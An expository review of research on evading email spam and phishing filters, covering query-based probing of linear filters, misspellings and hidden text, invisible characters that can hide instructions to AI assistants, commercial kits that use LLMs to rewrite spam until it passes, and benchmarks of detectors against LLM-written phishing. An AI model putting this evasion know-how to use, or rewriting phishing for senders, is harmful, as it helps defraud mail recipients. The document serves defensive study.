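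Lowd and Meek tested retraining under favourable conditions. The attacker used the same list of words before and after the filter was retrained, and could not search for new ones. Lowd and Meek also chose how heavily to weight the new examples based on performance on the test messages, which tends to make results look better than they would on new mail. They described the experiments as preliminary, and wrote that they assumed and hoped that operators could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

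They were sceptical about two other defences. A filter could look for long lists of unrelated words, but the attacker could hide the words in plausible text, for example by copying paragraphs that contain them or generating sentences with a language model. A filter could also give some wrong verdicts on purpose, but an attacker can overcome this by repeating each test. If the filter reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, independently each time, the majority of five identical tests is wrong less than 1% of the time. The attack then takes about five times as many tests, but the noise does not prevent it. The people whom Ke and colleagues recruited had too few attempts to repeat their tests in this way.

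### How many tests an attacker needs in theory

A list of innocent words can disguise many messages, but Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied how to get one particular message past the filter with as few changes as possible. Dalvi and colleagues had calculated this minimal disguise for an attacker who knows all the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek's attacker knows none of them and can only make membership queries, which means choosing a message and learning whether the filter blocks it.

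The attacker starts with an ideal message, xᵃ, such as the advertisement that would sell the most. Any other version x has a cost:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest value of a(x) among the messages the filter delivers. The attacker also starts with one blocked message and one delivered message, which are easy for anyone who uses email to obtain.

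For some filters, an attacker can't reach that minimum, or come close to it, with a number of queries that is polynomial in the size of the problem. Polynomial here means, roughly, that each added feature makes the search longer but doesn't double its length. Suppose a filter delivers only two exact messages and blocks all others. An attacker who has one of them and would prefer the other can find it only by luck or by trying an exponential number of possibilities. But nobody could use such a filter for email, and the filters that people did use were mostly linear.

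Lowd and Meek proved that when a linear filter uses continuous features, which can take any value on a scale, an attacker can find a disguise whose cost is as close to the minimum as desired. The lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost. Suppose the score must fall by 3. Each unit of change in feature A lowers it by 2 at a cost of 1, and each unit of change in feature B lowers it by 3 at a cost of 2. Changing A alone takes 1.5 units and costs 1.5, while changing B alone costs 2. Any mixture costs more than A alone because B lowers the score less per unit of cost.

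To find the best feature, the attacker can compare the weights by starting from a message very close to the threshold and seeing how much each feature has to change before the verdict does. A feature with a large weight needs only a small change. The attacker can narrow down the exact amount by repeatedly halving the range, which keeps the number of queries manageable because 20 halvings reduce the range by a factor of about a million. The proof assumes that the attacker can change a feature as much as necessary, which few properties of a real email allow.

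Words are harder because each is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot change them gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Suppose a filter blocks messages that score above 11 and has three words with weights of 3, 5 and 8. A fourth word with a weight of 0.5 matters only because 3 and 8 add up to exactly 11, so adding it takes the total over the threshold. If the threshold were 10, no combination of the other three would come close enough for the fourth to matter. With thousands of words, checking whether some combination hits the exact total can take extremely long.

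This gives a filter less protection than it might seem to, because attackers don't need to know every weight. If every change counts equally, they can always find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, again with a polynomial number of queries. They begin with the delivered message, which may differ from the ideal one in hundreds of words. They undo any unnecessary change, and replace any two changes with a single new one if the message still gets through. Lowd and Meek show that when neither step is possible, the disguise has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would do more than the two least useful ones in the current disguise, so the attacker could still replace those two with it.

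The guarantee does not cover cases where some changes weaken a spam message more than others. Removing the product's name, for example, weakens it much more than removing most other words.

### The Hotmail experiment

Lowd and Meek tested a faster version of this second method on filters trained on the same 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated attacker could add or disguise words from a list, and each word added or disguised counted as one change. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

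| Filter | Words available | Changes: median / maximum | Tests: median / maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 / 723 | 261,000 / 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common ones | 34 / 761 | 25,000 / 656,000 |
| Logistic regression | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 / 49 | 119,000 / 646,000 |
| Logistic regression | 1,000 common ones | 12 / 72 | 10,000 / 95,000 |

The typical disguise needed 11% to 17% more changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more, compared with a theoretical limit of 100%. Cutting the word list to 1,000 words reduced the number of tests by about 90%, and the disguises needed only a few more changes. Choosing those 1,000 words at random from the filter's vocabulary worked about as well as using common ones, so attackers don't need to know much about a filter's features to find a good disguise.

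Even in the easiest of these cases, disguising one email took thousands of test messages. Of the attempts, 16% against naive Bayes and 28% against logistic regression failed at the first step, because no change to the words in the body altered the verdict. Lowd and Meek left these failures out of the medians. They expected that an attacker could usually succeed by starting from a different pair of messages.

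### What limits testing in practice

In Lowd and Meek's model, the attacker immediately learns the filter's final decision on every test message, and the filter doesn't change during the attack. Real mail services differ in several ways, some of which protect them more than others.

Most services hide the filter's score from senders, but this gives limited protection. If the score were visible, an attacker could learn the weight of each word in a linear filter with about one test per word, or roughly 23,000 tests for the whole dictionary. With only yes-or-no verdicts, the thorough search took between 62,000 and 69,000 tests to find the strongest words, about three times as many. The quicker search found useful words in far fewer tests.

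Hiding the filter's verdict from spammers is more effective. Graham-Cumming argued that a service can easily defeat active attacks by giving spammers no feedback, such as delivery errors or remote images that load when someone opens a message. Remote images are an unreliable signal anyway. Wittel and Wu point out that they show only that something opened the message, possibly from a junk folder. But an attacker with an account on the same service can check the inbox. A company can limit this by restricting who gets a mailbox, but a public webmail provider gives one to almost anybody.

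Testing with an account is also less reliable than it used to be, because services such as Microsoft's keep filtering after delivery. A test message that is in the inbox after one minute may be gone an hour later. Waiting for a final result slows the attacker down, although Lowd and Meek note that attackers can run many tests at once. Waiting also gives the operator more time to retrain the filter, which may make earlier results out of date. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter today would still be useful tomorrow.

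Whether the tests are worthwhile for an attacker depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 tests reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. A provider can make testing harder by limiting how many accounts one person can open and how much suspicious mail each can receive. If an account could receive 100 test messages before the provider closed it, an attacker would need 31 accounts for the quicker search against naive Bayes and 620 for the thorough one. The tests can also damage the sender's reputation, and then the attacker can't easily tell whether the filter blocked a message because of its wording or the address it came from.

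Filters that learn separately from each user's mail are harder still to test. In 2002, Graham argued that the most innocent words in a person's mail are the names of friends and the vocabulary of their job, which spammers have no way of knowing. An attacker's test account reveals little about another user's filter, because the two accounts receive different mail. Graham-Cumming needed 10,000 messages to learn the right words for one person. Lowd and Meek's results, by contrast, apply to filters that many users share. They trained shared filters because individual users had labelled too few messages, which is also a problem for anyone building personal filters. A service can combine the two, but the shared part will still treat a message sent to the attacker's test account much as it treats one sent to the victim.

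### Kits that automate the tests

Criminals can now buy software that does this testing for them. Varonis' *SpamGPT* (2025) describes a $5,000 kit that sends test messages to accounts the attacker controls and checks whether they arrive in the inbox or the spam folder. If a message lands in spam, the attacker can edit the text or switch to another mail server before sending the full campaign. Abnormal AI, which also sells email security, found a similar pre-send check in another kit, InboxPrime AI.

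TheMailer, a more recent kit, uses a language model to rewrite a message when a test copy lands in the spam folder, then tries again. TechRadar's *While attackers use AI to create better phishing lures* describes an analysis of the kit by Varonis researchers. Operators use their own accounts to connect it to commercial models, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The seller has advertised it on a criminal forum since March 2026 for $3,000 to $6,000.

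There is much less evidence about how well these kits work. SpamGPT's seller guarantees delivery to inboxes at Gmail, Outlook and other large providers, but Varonis did not publish a test of that claim. For TheMailer, TechRadar reports more than 24,000 views of the advertisements and a screenshot of a list of 145,133 email addresses, most of them belonging to Japanese businesses and universities. Neither figure shows that anyone bought the kit or received a message from it. TechRadar does not compare the share of messages that reach real recipients' inboxes with and without the rewriting loop, which would be a useful measurement.

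The loop plausibly has an advantage over the searches that Lowd and Meek studied, because it only has to find one version that passes, without learning how the filter works. If each rewrite had an independent 10% chance of passing, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance that at least one passed, whereas the Hotmail experiment used thousands of tests. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because the rewritten messages usually share features such as the sender, the link and the request. If one of those triggers the filter, changing the wording won't help.

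## Making the filter read something other than what the recipient sees

Rewording a message to get it past a filter can make the message less effective. Attackers can largely avoid this problem by changing what the filter processes while leaving what the recipient sees almost the same. They can do this because much email arrives as HTML, the code behind web pages. The recipient's mail program renders the code, turning it into a page with fonts, colours and pictures. A filter usually works from the code itself. It extracts the text (parsing), splits it into words or fragments, and scores the result. Any of these steps can produce something different from what a person would read on the screen.

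### Misspellings and look-alike characters

People can usually read a word that contains a stray letter, a digit in place of a letter, or a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one. For a program, the altered word is a different string of characters, so the filter fails when it splits the text into the units it has weights for. A filter with a fixed dictionary has no entry for the altered word, so the word adds nothing to the score. The message in the earlier example scored 9.0 against a threshold of 6.9. Disguising one of its three spammy words lowers the score by 3.0, which is enough to get the message through. Transformers split words into fragments and so have few unknown words, but the fragments of a misspelled word may have little in common with those of the original.

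In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025; journal version in *Computers and Security*, 2026), Hotoğlu, Sen and Can measured the damage attacks did to six neural-network filters. They used three public collections: SpamAssassin (9,354 messages), Enron Spam (33,716) and TREC 2007 (75,419). They trained the filters on 80% of each collection and used the rest for the attacks. They removed links, numbers and punctuation, so the filters had little except words to analyse.

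The simulated attacker gave each word separately to one of the filters, an LSTM, and recorded the word's spam probability. The attacker then altered the words with the most extreme probabilities, up to 3% of the words in the collection. The table shows percentage accuracy on Enron Spam.

| Filter | No attack | Letters inserted | Words deleted | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (processes words in order) | 98.6 | 64.4 | 65.4 | 96.3 |
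| LSTM with attention (gives some words more weight) | 99.1 | 79.9 | 80.5 | 97.4 |
| CNN (looks for short word patterns) | 98.9 | 77.1 | 77.6 | 97.1 |
| Dense network (the simplest design) | 98.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 96.8 |
| Transformer trained only on this mail | 97.2 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| DistilBERT (transformer already trained on general text) | 97.3 | 63.7 | 81.3 | 93.8 |

Inserting letters into words harmed the first five filters almost exactly as much as deleting words. These filters look up whole words in a dictionary, so a new spelling probably had the same effect as removing the word. DistilBERT, which uses word fragments, performed much worse with misspelled words than with missing ones, perhaps because the stray fragments counted as misleading evidence.

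About half of the messages were spam, so a filter that delivered everything would be about 50% accurate. Hotoğlu and colleagues published counts of missed spam and wrongly blocked mail that do not fit their own definitions, so overall accuracy is the safest figure to use. They attribute the loss of accuracy to spam that the filters mistook for legitimate mail. If such spam accounts for nearly all of the LSTM's errors after letters were inserted, the LSTM missed about 70% of the spam.

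The results depended heavily on how the attacker chose the words. With two other selection methods, the LSTM's accuracy stayed at about 96% under the same kind of attack. The damaging method requires the probability a filter assigns to individual words, which attackers would have to get from a filter of their own. In this experiment, words chosen using the LSTM also reduced the other five filters' accuracy by between 12 and 34 percentage points, although all six filters had been trained on the same mail.

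Nobody checked whether people could still read the altered messages. At the level of change in the table, a nine-letter word gains about three stray letters, which many recipients would notice. Hotoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that altering so many words may be impractical and that it is hard to verify the result still works as spam. The attacks did less damage on TREC 2007, where the researchers altered only 0.3% of the words.

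They also added a whole sentence typical of legitimate mail to spam, which did little harm to most of the filters. The LSTM's accuracy fell by only 0.1 points and the dense network's by 7. The published figure for the CNN is a 40-point fall, but this contradicts the paper's text and may come from two swapped rows. Most of the large losses came from adding a spam sentence to legitimate messages, which someone trying to get spam delivered has no reason to do and usually can't.

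### Correcting words before scoring them

One defence is to correct the misspellings before the filter classifies the email. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) tested a spelling corrector that could make up to two single-character edits per word, and a program that separates words an attacker has run together. They trained five types of model with and without these steps, on 96,000 legitimate and 24,000 phishing emails.

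They then used automated tools to alter characters in 498 later phishing emails until each model labelled the email legitimate. They cleaned the emails that had fooled a model and gave them back to it. The table shows the percentage the model then caught, for two of the attack tools. In these tests, Word2Vec represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it.

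| Model | DeepWordBug: ordinary cleaning / with correction | TextBugger: ordinary cleaning / with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 16 / 94 | 36 / 56 |
| Random forest | 16 / 87 | 33 / 78 |
| Neural network | 18 / 89 | 42 / 63 |
| Nearest neighbours | 17 / 47 | 17 / 39 |
| Support vector machine | 85 / 78 | 36 / 68 |

Correction helped in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was the support vector machine, which is odd because ordinary cleaning alone recovered 85% of the emails for that model and less than 20% for every other. Under a third attack, which Kulal and colleagues designed, correction raised the result for a support vector machine from 19% to 87%. Correction was generally less effective against TextBugger, which often altered more than half of the words in an email.

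These figures overstate the protection, because the tools attacked the models without the corrector in place. The attack fooled the logistic regression model trained on corrected text in 97% of attempts before the corrector restored enough words to reverse most of those results. An attacker who could test messages against the complete filter would keep only the changes that survived correction. The tools also attacked each model separately, so the two figures in each pair come from different sets of altered emails.

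Correction can also do harm by turning a name or a product code into an unrelated word. On unaltered later mail, it improved results for 9 of the 15 combinations of model and word representation, but the best F1 score was 86.6% without correction and 84.4% with it. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged messages that are phishing. Both scores may be too high. The phishing emails in this test dated from 2015 to 2024 and the legitimate ones from 2001 and 2002, and the training mail had a similar gap, so the models may partly have learned to tell old mail from new.

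### Encoding words so that misspellings matter less

A corrector has to decide which word the sender meant. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) avoided that decision in *RETVec* by giving a misspelled word nearly the same numerical representation as the correct one. Their system, built at Google, has no dictionary. It converts each of a word's first 16 characters into a 24-digit binary code, and a small neural network turns these codes into 256 numbers. They trained the network on words from 157 languages, with up to a quarter of the characters in a word altered, to produce similar numbers for different versions of the same word. A classifier that uses these numbers therefore gets similar input whether or not the sender has misspelled the word.

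Bursztein and colleagues tested the encoding on a classifier that sorts news articles by subject, using DeepWordBug, TextBugger and one other attack. The attacker could repeatedly test changes against the classifier. The attacks still succeeded 44.8% of the time on average, compared with 71.3% when the same classifier used SentencePiece, a common method of splitting text into fragments. Without the small network, the attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time, so nearly all of the improvement came from the character codes.

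Google (2023) reports that adopting the encoding in Gmail improved the spam detection rate by 38%, reduced the false positive rate by 19.4% and cut the model's use of specialised processors by 83%. Bursztein and colleagues explain that the 38% means the new version caught 38% of the spam that the old one would have missed, which raised recall by about 0.51 percentage points at a false positive rate of 0.80%. This implies that the old version missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%. A false positive rate of 0.80% would be too high for a complete filter, but this model is only one part of Gmail's.

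The Gmail result is stronger evidence than the news experiment because it comes from real spam, but only Google can check it. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from handling disguised words. Some may have come from ordinary text, on which the encoding did slightly better in other tests. The comparison used stored mail, so the senders had not had a chance to respond to the change.

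### Text that the recipient never sees

Attackers can also hide text in an email, for example by giving it the same colour as the background or shrinking it to nothing. If the hidden text is innocent, the filter can parse it and split it into words correctly but still give the email the wrong score, because it counts words the recipient can't see. Hidden text serves the same purpose as the visible padding that spammers used in the early 2000s, but it doesn't make the message look strange.

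Hidden characters inside words cause problems earlier in the process. Cisco Talos, a threat research group at the networking company Cisco, describes attackers using them to stop email parsers from recognising the name of the brand a message imitates. In another phishing email, the visible text was in English, but hidden French words misled Microsoft's language detection. Cisco Talos also gave the complete code of a phishing email to a small language model, GPT-4o mini. Once the email included a little hidden text, the model classified it as an attempt to schedule a meeting instead of a request for action. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often this would work.

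Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than one million phishing emails with hidden text between April and mid-July 2026, in a campaign that offered rewards and gift cards from retailers. The senders hid stories and everyday notes in the messages, and combined several hiding methods in case a filter recognised one.

Barracuda sells email security, and its figure counts messages that its own systems detected. The figure does not measure how many similar messages reached an inbox, what share of all phishing they made up, or how many a filter would have missed if it had ignored the hidden text. The count shows that attackers use hidden text on a large scale, but it is not evidence that hidden text gets more messages delivered.

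Cisco Talos recommends the direct remedy of removing hidden text before scoring the message. A filter can't block every message with hidden content, because legitimate senders also hide things, such as tracking images and alternative layouts for phones. Cisco Talos found hidden content much more often in spam than in legitimate mail during about a month in 2025. But the sample consisted of messages that customers had reclassified, so it may not be typical of the mail they received.

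### Judging the page instead of the code

If an attacker puts the text of a message in a picture, the filter's parser finds no text to extract, so the filter has to score the message on other evidence, such as the sender's reputation. QR codes hide links in the same way. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports Barracuda's finding that nearly a fifth of attacks in 2025 used malicious QR codes, and that some campaigns split a code into pieces or placed one code inside another. A filter that examines each picture separately may not recognise a piece of a code, but the recipient's phone scans the complete code on the screen.

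A filter can counter all of these tricks by rendering the message and analysing the result. Microsoft (2026) says Defender can take a picture of a message and extract the visible words with optical character recognition (OCR). The picture leaves out hidden words, includes words inside images, and shows a split QR code as a whole.

Rendering takes more computing than processing the code, and mail programs can display the same message differently, so the filter's picture may differ from the recipient's. Rendering also leaves ordinary misspellings in place, because they are visible on the page. OCR may read a Cyrillic letter as the Latin one it resembles, but a filter that needs to be sure of this has to normalise the text by converting characters to a standard form and deleting invisible ones before it matches or scores words.

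### When the disguise gives the message away

Disguising a word removes one piece of evidence but can add another. Suppose a spammer uses an invisible character to hide a word that is 20 times more common in spam than in legitimate mail, which lowers the spam score by 3.0. If the filter checks for such characters and they are 100 times more common in spam, they add 4.6. The disguised message then scores 1.6 higher than the original.

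Microsoft researchers found a large campaign while searching email for a rare group of invisible characters that attackers can use to hide instructions to AI assistants. The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Daily volume peaked at 2.37 million. Most of the messages advertised business loans, and the senders had split financial words by inserting the characters into them. The characters were a good signal because ordinary mail rarely contains them except in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which Microsoft had to exclude.

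The invisible characters were useful for finding the campaign but much less important for blocking it. Microsoft reports that other layers, such as sender and link reputation, flagged more than 99% of the messages without relying on the characters. It does not say how many would have been flagged if the financial words had been intact, so the figure does not show whether the disguise helped the senders. The campaign started before the senders adopted the characters and continued after they largely stopped using them in May, so a rule that looked only for these characters would have missed both periods.

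Clean prose gives no such signal, because it contains nothing to normalise, correct or reveal. Hotoğlu and colleagues tested their six filters on 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had written from scratch. DistilBERT classified 71% correctly, and the other five scored between 32% and 46%, worse than guessing. But the filters were trained on much older mail, and GPT-3.5 also wrote the legitimate messages, so unfamiliar subjects and style may explain the result as well as evasion does.

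Kulal and colleagues tried their corrector on 88 phishing emails written by ChatGPT and Llama. It lowered the share caught by four of the five Word2Vec models, in one case from 93% to 47%. With two other ways of representing words, it helped in 8 of 10 cases. Most of the differences were only a few emails. The test also included no legitimate mail, so it can't show whether the models that caught more phishing would also have blocked more wanted messages.

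## Rewriting the message with a language model

Padding, misspellings and hidden text leave most of the original message unchanged. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to write, rewrite and classify messages, can replace nearly all of the wording. The new version keeps the same request and link but reads like ordinary correspondence.

### What a rewrite does to the score

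Suppose a message contains three words that are each 20 times more common in spam than in legitimate mail, two misspellings that are each 5 times more common, and a link to a domain that is 100 times more common. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common overall, the words add 9.0 to the log-odds score, the misspellings 3.2 and the link 4.6. The total is 16.8, which is 9.9 above the 99.9% threshold of 6.9. An attacker who keeps the link and changes one feature at a time has to remove all three words and correct at least one misspelling before the message gets through. Replacing only two of the words lowers the score to 10.8, so the filter still blocks the message. A rewrite can remove all three words and both misspellings at once, leaving only the link's 4.6.

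If the rewrite adds words typical of business mail, they lower the score further, as padding does. Because these words belong to the message, the filter can't detect them by looking for a list of unrelated words. But if the link's domain were 2,000 times more common in spam than in legitimate mail, it would add 7.6 to the score by itself, and removing the suspicious wording would not be enough to get the message past the filter.

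Correcting mistakes matters because much of the spam that filters learned from was badly written. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) describes a study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda. The study's lead author said attackers mainly use AI to fix typos and grammatical errors, and have not changed their strategy.

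*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that phishing written by commercial LLMs is closer to legitimate email in wording and meaning than older phishing is. This fits the log-odds explanation, but it does not show that the messages would pass a filter, because a message can share nearly all of its vocabulary with legitimate mail and still contain one feature that identifies it as phishing.

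Rewriting also changes the attacker's costs. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, the attacker pays separately for each altered feature, but an LLM alters them all for one small fee. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, paid $2.45 to rewrite 1,443 messages, or 0.17 cents each, and a spammer can send each version to thousands of people. The model also includes the loss from making a message less effective, which is harder to measure.

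### Early experiments

Josten and Weis tested their rewrites on SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter. They started with 2,399 spam messages from a public collection that was almost 20 years old and kept the ones that SpamAssassin caught. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the text but not the headers. For comparison, they replaced individual words using a dictionary that covered more than 750 spam-like terms. The table shows how many of the previously blocked messages got through.

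| Headers | Dictionary replacement | Rewriting by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, with addresses anonymised and dates updated | 0.4% (6 of 1,457) | 9.4% (107 of 1,135) |
| Mostly removed | 0% (0 of 189) | 73.7% (101 of 137) |

The 9.4% is closer than the headline 73.7% to what would happen to real mail, which arrives with its headers. With most of the headers gone, SpamAssassin missed 91% of the spam before any rewriting. It had little evidence besides the text against the few messages it still caught, so rewording usually got them through. Josten and Weis also report that 95.8% of the spam with reduced headers had passed by the end of the process, but 1,902 of those 2,003 messages had needed no rewriting.

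GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite 19% of the messages with full headers and 24% of those with reduced ones. If refusals count as failures, the attack succeeded 8% of the time with full headers and 56% with reduced ones. GPT-4o, a newer model, refused nearly 95% of the same requests, but attackers can avoid refusals by running an open model on their own computers. The experiment provides only weak evidence about filters trained on their users' mail, because Josten and Weis ran SpamAssassin with its default settings and do not report training it.

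*Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024) also tested commercial filters. It used 1,200 emails from the Nazario collection, which contains traditional phishing with deceptive requests and fake links, and 800 from a collection of financial scams that promise large sums of money. Half the emails in each set were legitimate. GPT-4o rewrote the phishing emails twice, once from instructions alone and once with three examples that the researchers had written to get past detectors. The table shows percentage accuracy on the original messages and on both kinds of rewrite.

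| Filter | Nazario phishing | Financial scams |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 96.8 / 94.3 / 88.0 | 97.9 / 92.3 / 92.0 |
| Proofpoint | 96.2 / 92.7 / 88.6 | 95.9 / 92.6 / 93.0 |
| SpamAssassin | 95.8 / 93.3 / 86.5 | 96.8 / 91.9 / 89.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 93.8 / 89.8 / 81.4 | 95.4 / 90.5 / 88.9 |
| Support vector machine | 91.4 / 89.6 / 80.3 | 96.1 / 90.3 / 87.1 |
| Logistic regression | 93.6 / 89.1 / 84.5 | 96.8 / 89.5 / 88.5 |

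These accuracy percentages understate the effect on phishing. The legitimate half of the mail did not change, so each point lost in accuracy means about two points lost in recall. Gmail missed 11 of the 600 original Nazario messages and 117 of the versions that GPT-4o wrote from examples. Afane and colleagues' published recall figures are less reliable than these counts because two columns in their results appear to be swapped.

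The test conditions were unusual in at least two ways. Gmail also blocked 27 of the 600 legitimate messages, or 4.5%, which no provider could accept in normal use. The old newsletters and discussions, or the accounts used to send them, probably looked suspicious. The phishing came from well-known public collections, so the filters may have recognised some of the original messages from earlier copies. If so, part of the loss came from the filters no longer recognising those messages, and new phishing written by a person would have caused it too.

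The three learned models gained 10 to 13 points on rewritten phishing after training on similar rewrites, so the messages still contained usable evidence.

Liu and Stirewalt's *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors* compares rewriting with padding on a DistilBERT filter. The filter caught 99.7% of the original phishing messages, 99.0% with innocent words added at the end, 95.9% with them added at the beginning, and 88.0% after an LLM rewrote the text. Rewriting reduced detection the most, as the log-odds example would suggest, but this is a student poster that tested only one filter and gave no figures for wrongly blocked mail.

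### A benchmark of ten detectors

The most extensive comparison is by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, who ran five detectors from academic research and five that people can install or use as a service. They did not train or adapt any of them to the test mail. They report results as the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

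TP is the number of phishing messages caught and FN the number missed. TN is the number of legitimate messages delivered and FP the number blocked. A perfect detector has an MCC of 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A negative score means the detector does worse than chance. Blocking every message maximizes a detector's recall but doesn't give it a high MCC.

Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on LLM-generated mail than on human-written mail. SecureNet, the best on human-written mail, fell from 0.7791 to 0.5276. If phishing and legitimate mail were equally common and SecureNet misclassified the same share of each, its error rate would have risen from 11% to 24%. The exception was Email Agent, which rose from 0.2174 to 0.2749.

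Chen and colleagues also compared versions of the same 1,600 phishing messages, changing only the method of rewriting. One method mostly replaced words with synonyms, and another let the LLM rewrite freely as long as names and similar details stayed consistent.

| Detector | MCC, synonyms | MCC, free rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.7356 | 0.4557 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.6560 | 0.4545 |
| ScamLLM | 0.5700 | 0.0122 |
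| Email Agent | 0.2396 | 0.1573 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.2257 | 0.4180 |
| XGBoost | 0.1653 | 0.0049 |
| Rspamd | 0.0943 | 0.1252 |
| PiMRef | 0.0869 | 0.1017 |
| SpamScanner | 0.0777 | 0.1145 |
| T5-Phishing | −0.0713 | −0.1050 |

The three detectors that did best against synonyms all did much worse against free rewriting, and ScamLLM did no better than chance. SpamAssassin did better against rewriting than against synonyms, which is surprising because Josten and Weis had found that rewriting affected it and word replacement barely did. The two results are not directly comparable, since MCC also depends on how much legitimate mail a detector blocks. But they show that free rewriting is not the more damaging method for every filter.

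Free rewriting seems to work partly by making the request less explicit. Chen and colleagues found that the rewritten messages SecureNet and PhishingV3 missed were 36 to 38 percentage points less likely than the ones they caught to mention logging in or an account, and 32 to 39 points less likely to ask the reader to submit information. Direct instructions to visit a link or page made no significant difference. The rewrites kept their original purpose, but nobody tested whether recipients would still do what the less explicit versions asked.

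The choice of LLM also mattered. With the same prompts and procedure, SecureNet scored 0.6416 on phishing from Llama and 0.1904 on phishing from Claude. On phishing from DeepSeek, SecureNet caught only 7.4% and XGBoost caught 87.8%, but their MCCs were nearly equal, at 0.1962 and 0.1973. If phishing and legitimate mail were equally common, these figures imply that SecureNet blocked almost no legitimate mail and XGBoost blocked about 72% of it. Neither would have been useful, but SecureNet might have caught more phishing with a lower threshold, whereas XGBoost was already flagging most mail of both kinds.

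### When legitimate mail is LLM-written too

A filter might do better if it looked for attempts to persuade rather than individual words. Phishing often appeals to authority or claims that time is short, and a rewritten message has to keep some of this pressure to work. Chen and colleagues tested this idea by scoring messages on pairs of persuasion principles, such as authority combined with scarcity.

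In human-written mail, phishing scored higher than legitimate mail on every reported pair. On the pair that separated the two best, a randomly chosen phishing message outscored a randomly chosen legitimate one about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. In LLM-generated mail, phishing scored higher on only 2 of the 21 pairs, and on the better of those a phishing message outscored a legitimate one about 52% of the time. Legitimate mail scored slightly higher on 12 pairs, and the other 7 showed no significant difference.

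LLMs increased persuasion in phishing, but they also increased it in legitimate mail, often by more. For example, the median score for liking, which covers attempts to seem friendly and agreeable, rose by 0.70 in phishing and 0.81 in legitimate mail.

The log-odds formula shows why this makes a feature useless. Suppose a friendly, persuasive tone occurs in 40% of phishing and 10% of legitimate mail. The tone then adds ln 4, or about 1.4, to a message's score. If LLMs raise those shares to 80% and 75%, it adds less than 0.1, even though it is now twice as common in phishing. The evidence can weaken even if attackers do nothing, because ordinary people also use LLMs to write their mail. How quickly it weakens depends on how many of them do so, which tests on prepared collections can't measure.

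The effect on a filter depends on how it uses the evidence. Messages with higher liking scores were more likely to get past SecureNet but less likely to get past XGBoost and Rspamd.

### Separating the rewrite from other changes

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's comparison between human-written and LLM-generated mail does not establish that LLMs have made phishing harder to detect. The two groups came from different datasets, with different subjects, dates and legitimate messages. Any of these differences could reduce a detector's accuracy.

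Several of the detectors also performed poorly before any rewriting. T5-Phishing scored 0.0815 on human-written mail and PiMRef scored 0.0831, so they had hardly any accuracy to lose. These scores may reflect the test more than the detectors. PiMRef checks claims about identity against a store of known facts, which is difficult if the test data contains no reliable sender. T5-Phishing came from research on phishing sent from within an organisation, and ScamLLM's designers built it to recognise malicious instructions to chatbots. Examining the few detectors that worked well on human-written mail is therefore more informative than counting how many of the ten declined. The comparison of rewriting methods is also stronger evidence, because it used the same original phishing throughout.

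*CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects more carefully by holding the legitimate mail constant while changing who wrote the phishing. A trained detector that used word frequencies caught 91.7% of the LLM-written phishing and 89.8% of the human-written phishing. Detectors that represented the meaning of the text as numbers did not lose recall either. However, a rule that compared the words in a message with those in known phishing caught only 27.2% of the LLM-written messages, down from 44.0% of the human-written ones. Rewriting a message removes the particular words that such a rule matches, but a trained detector can use whatever evidence remains.

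Changing the legitimate mail did much more harm. Hakim and colleagues set thresholds that wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate messages in older public collections, then applied them to DataPhish 2025, a newer collection of human- and LLM-written email. The trained detectors blocked 20.2% to 22.9% of its legitimate mail. A hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get roughly 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. The detectors could still rank phishing above legitimate mail fairly well, but the old thresholds were wrong for the new collection. An operator who saw accuracy fall this far after 2023 might easily blame LLM-written phishing, even if the cause was a change in legitimate mail.

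These results are consistent with the finding that free rewriting can defeat a detector. Attackers who keep rewriting until a test message passes select the versions that the filter handles worst, which is a harder test than a fixed set of rewrites. But Hakim and colleagues show that using an LLM to write the message is not enough on its own to evade a competent trained detector.

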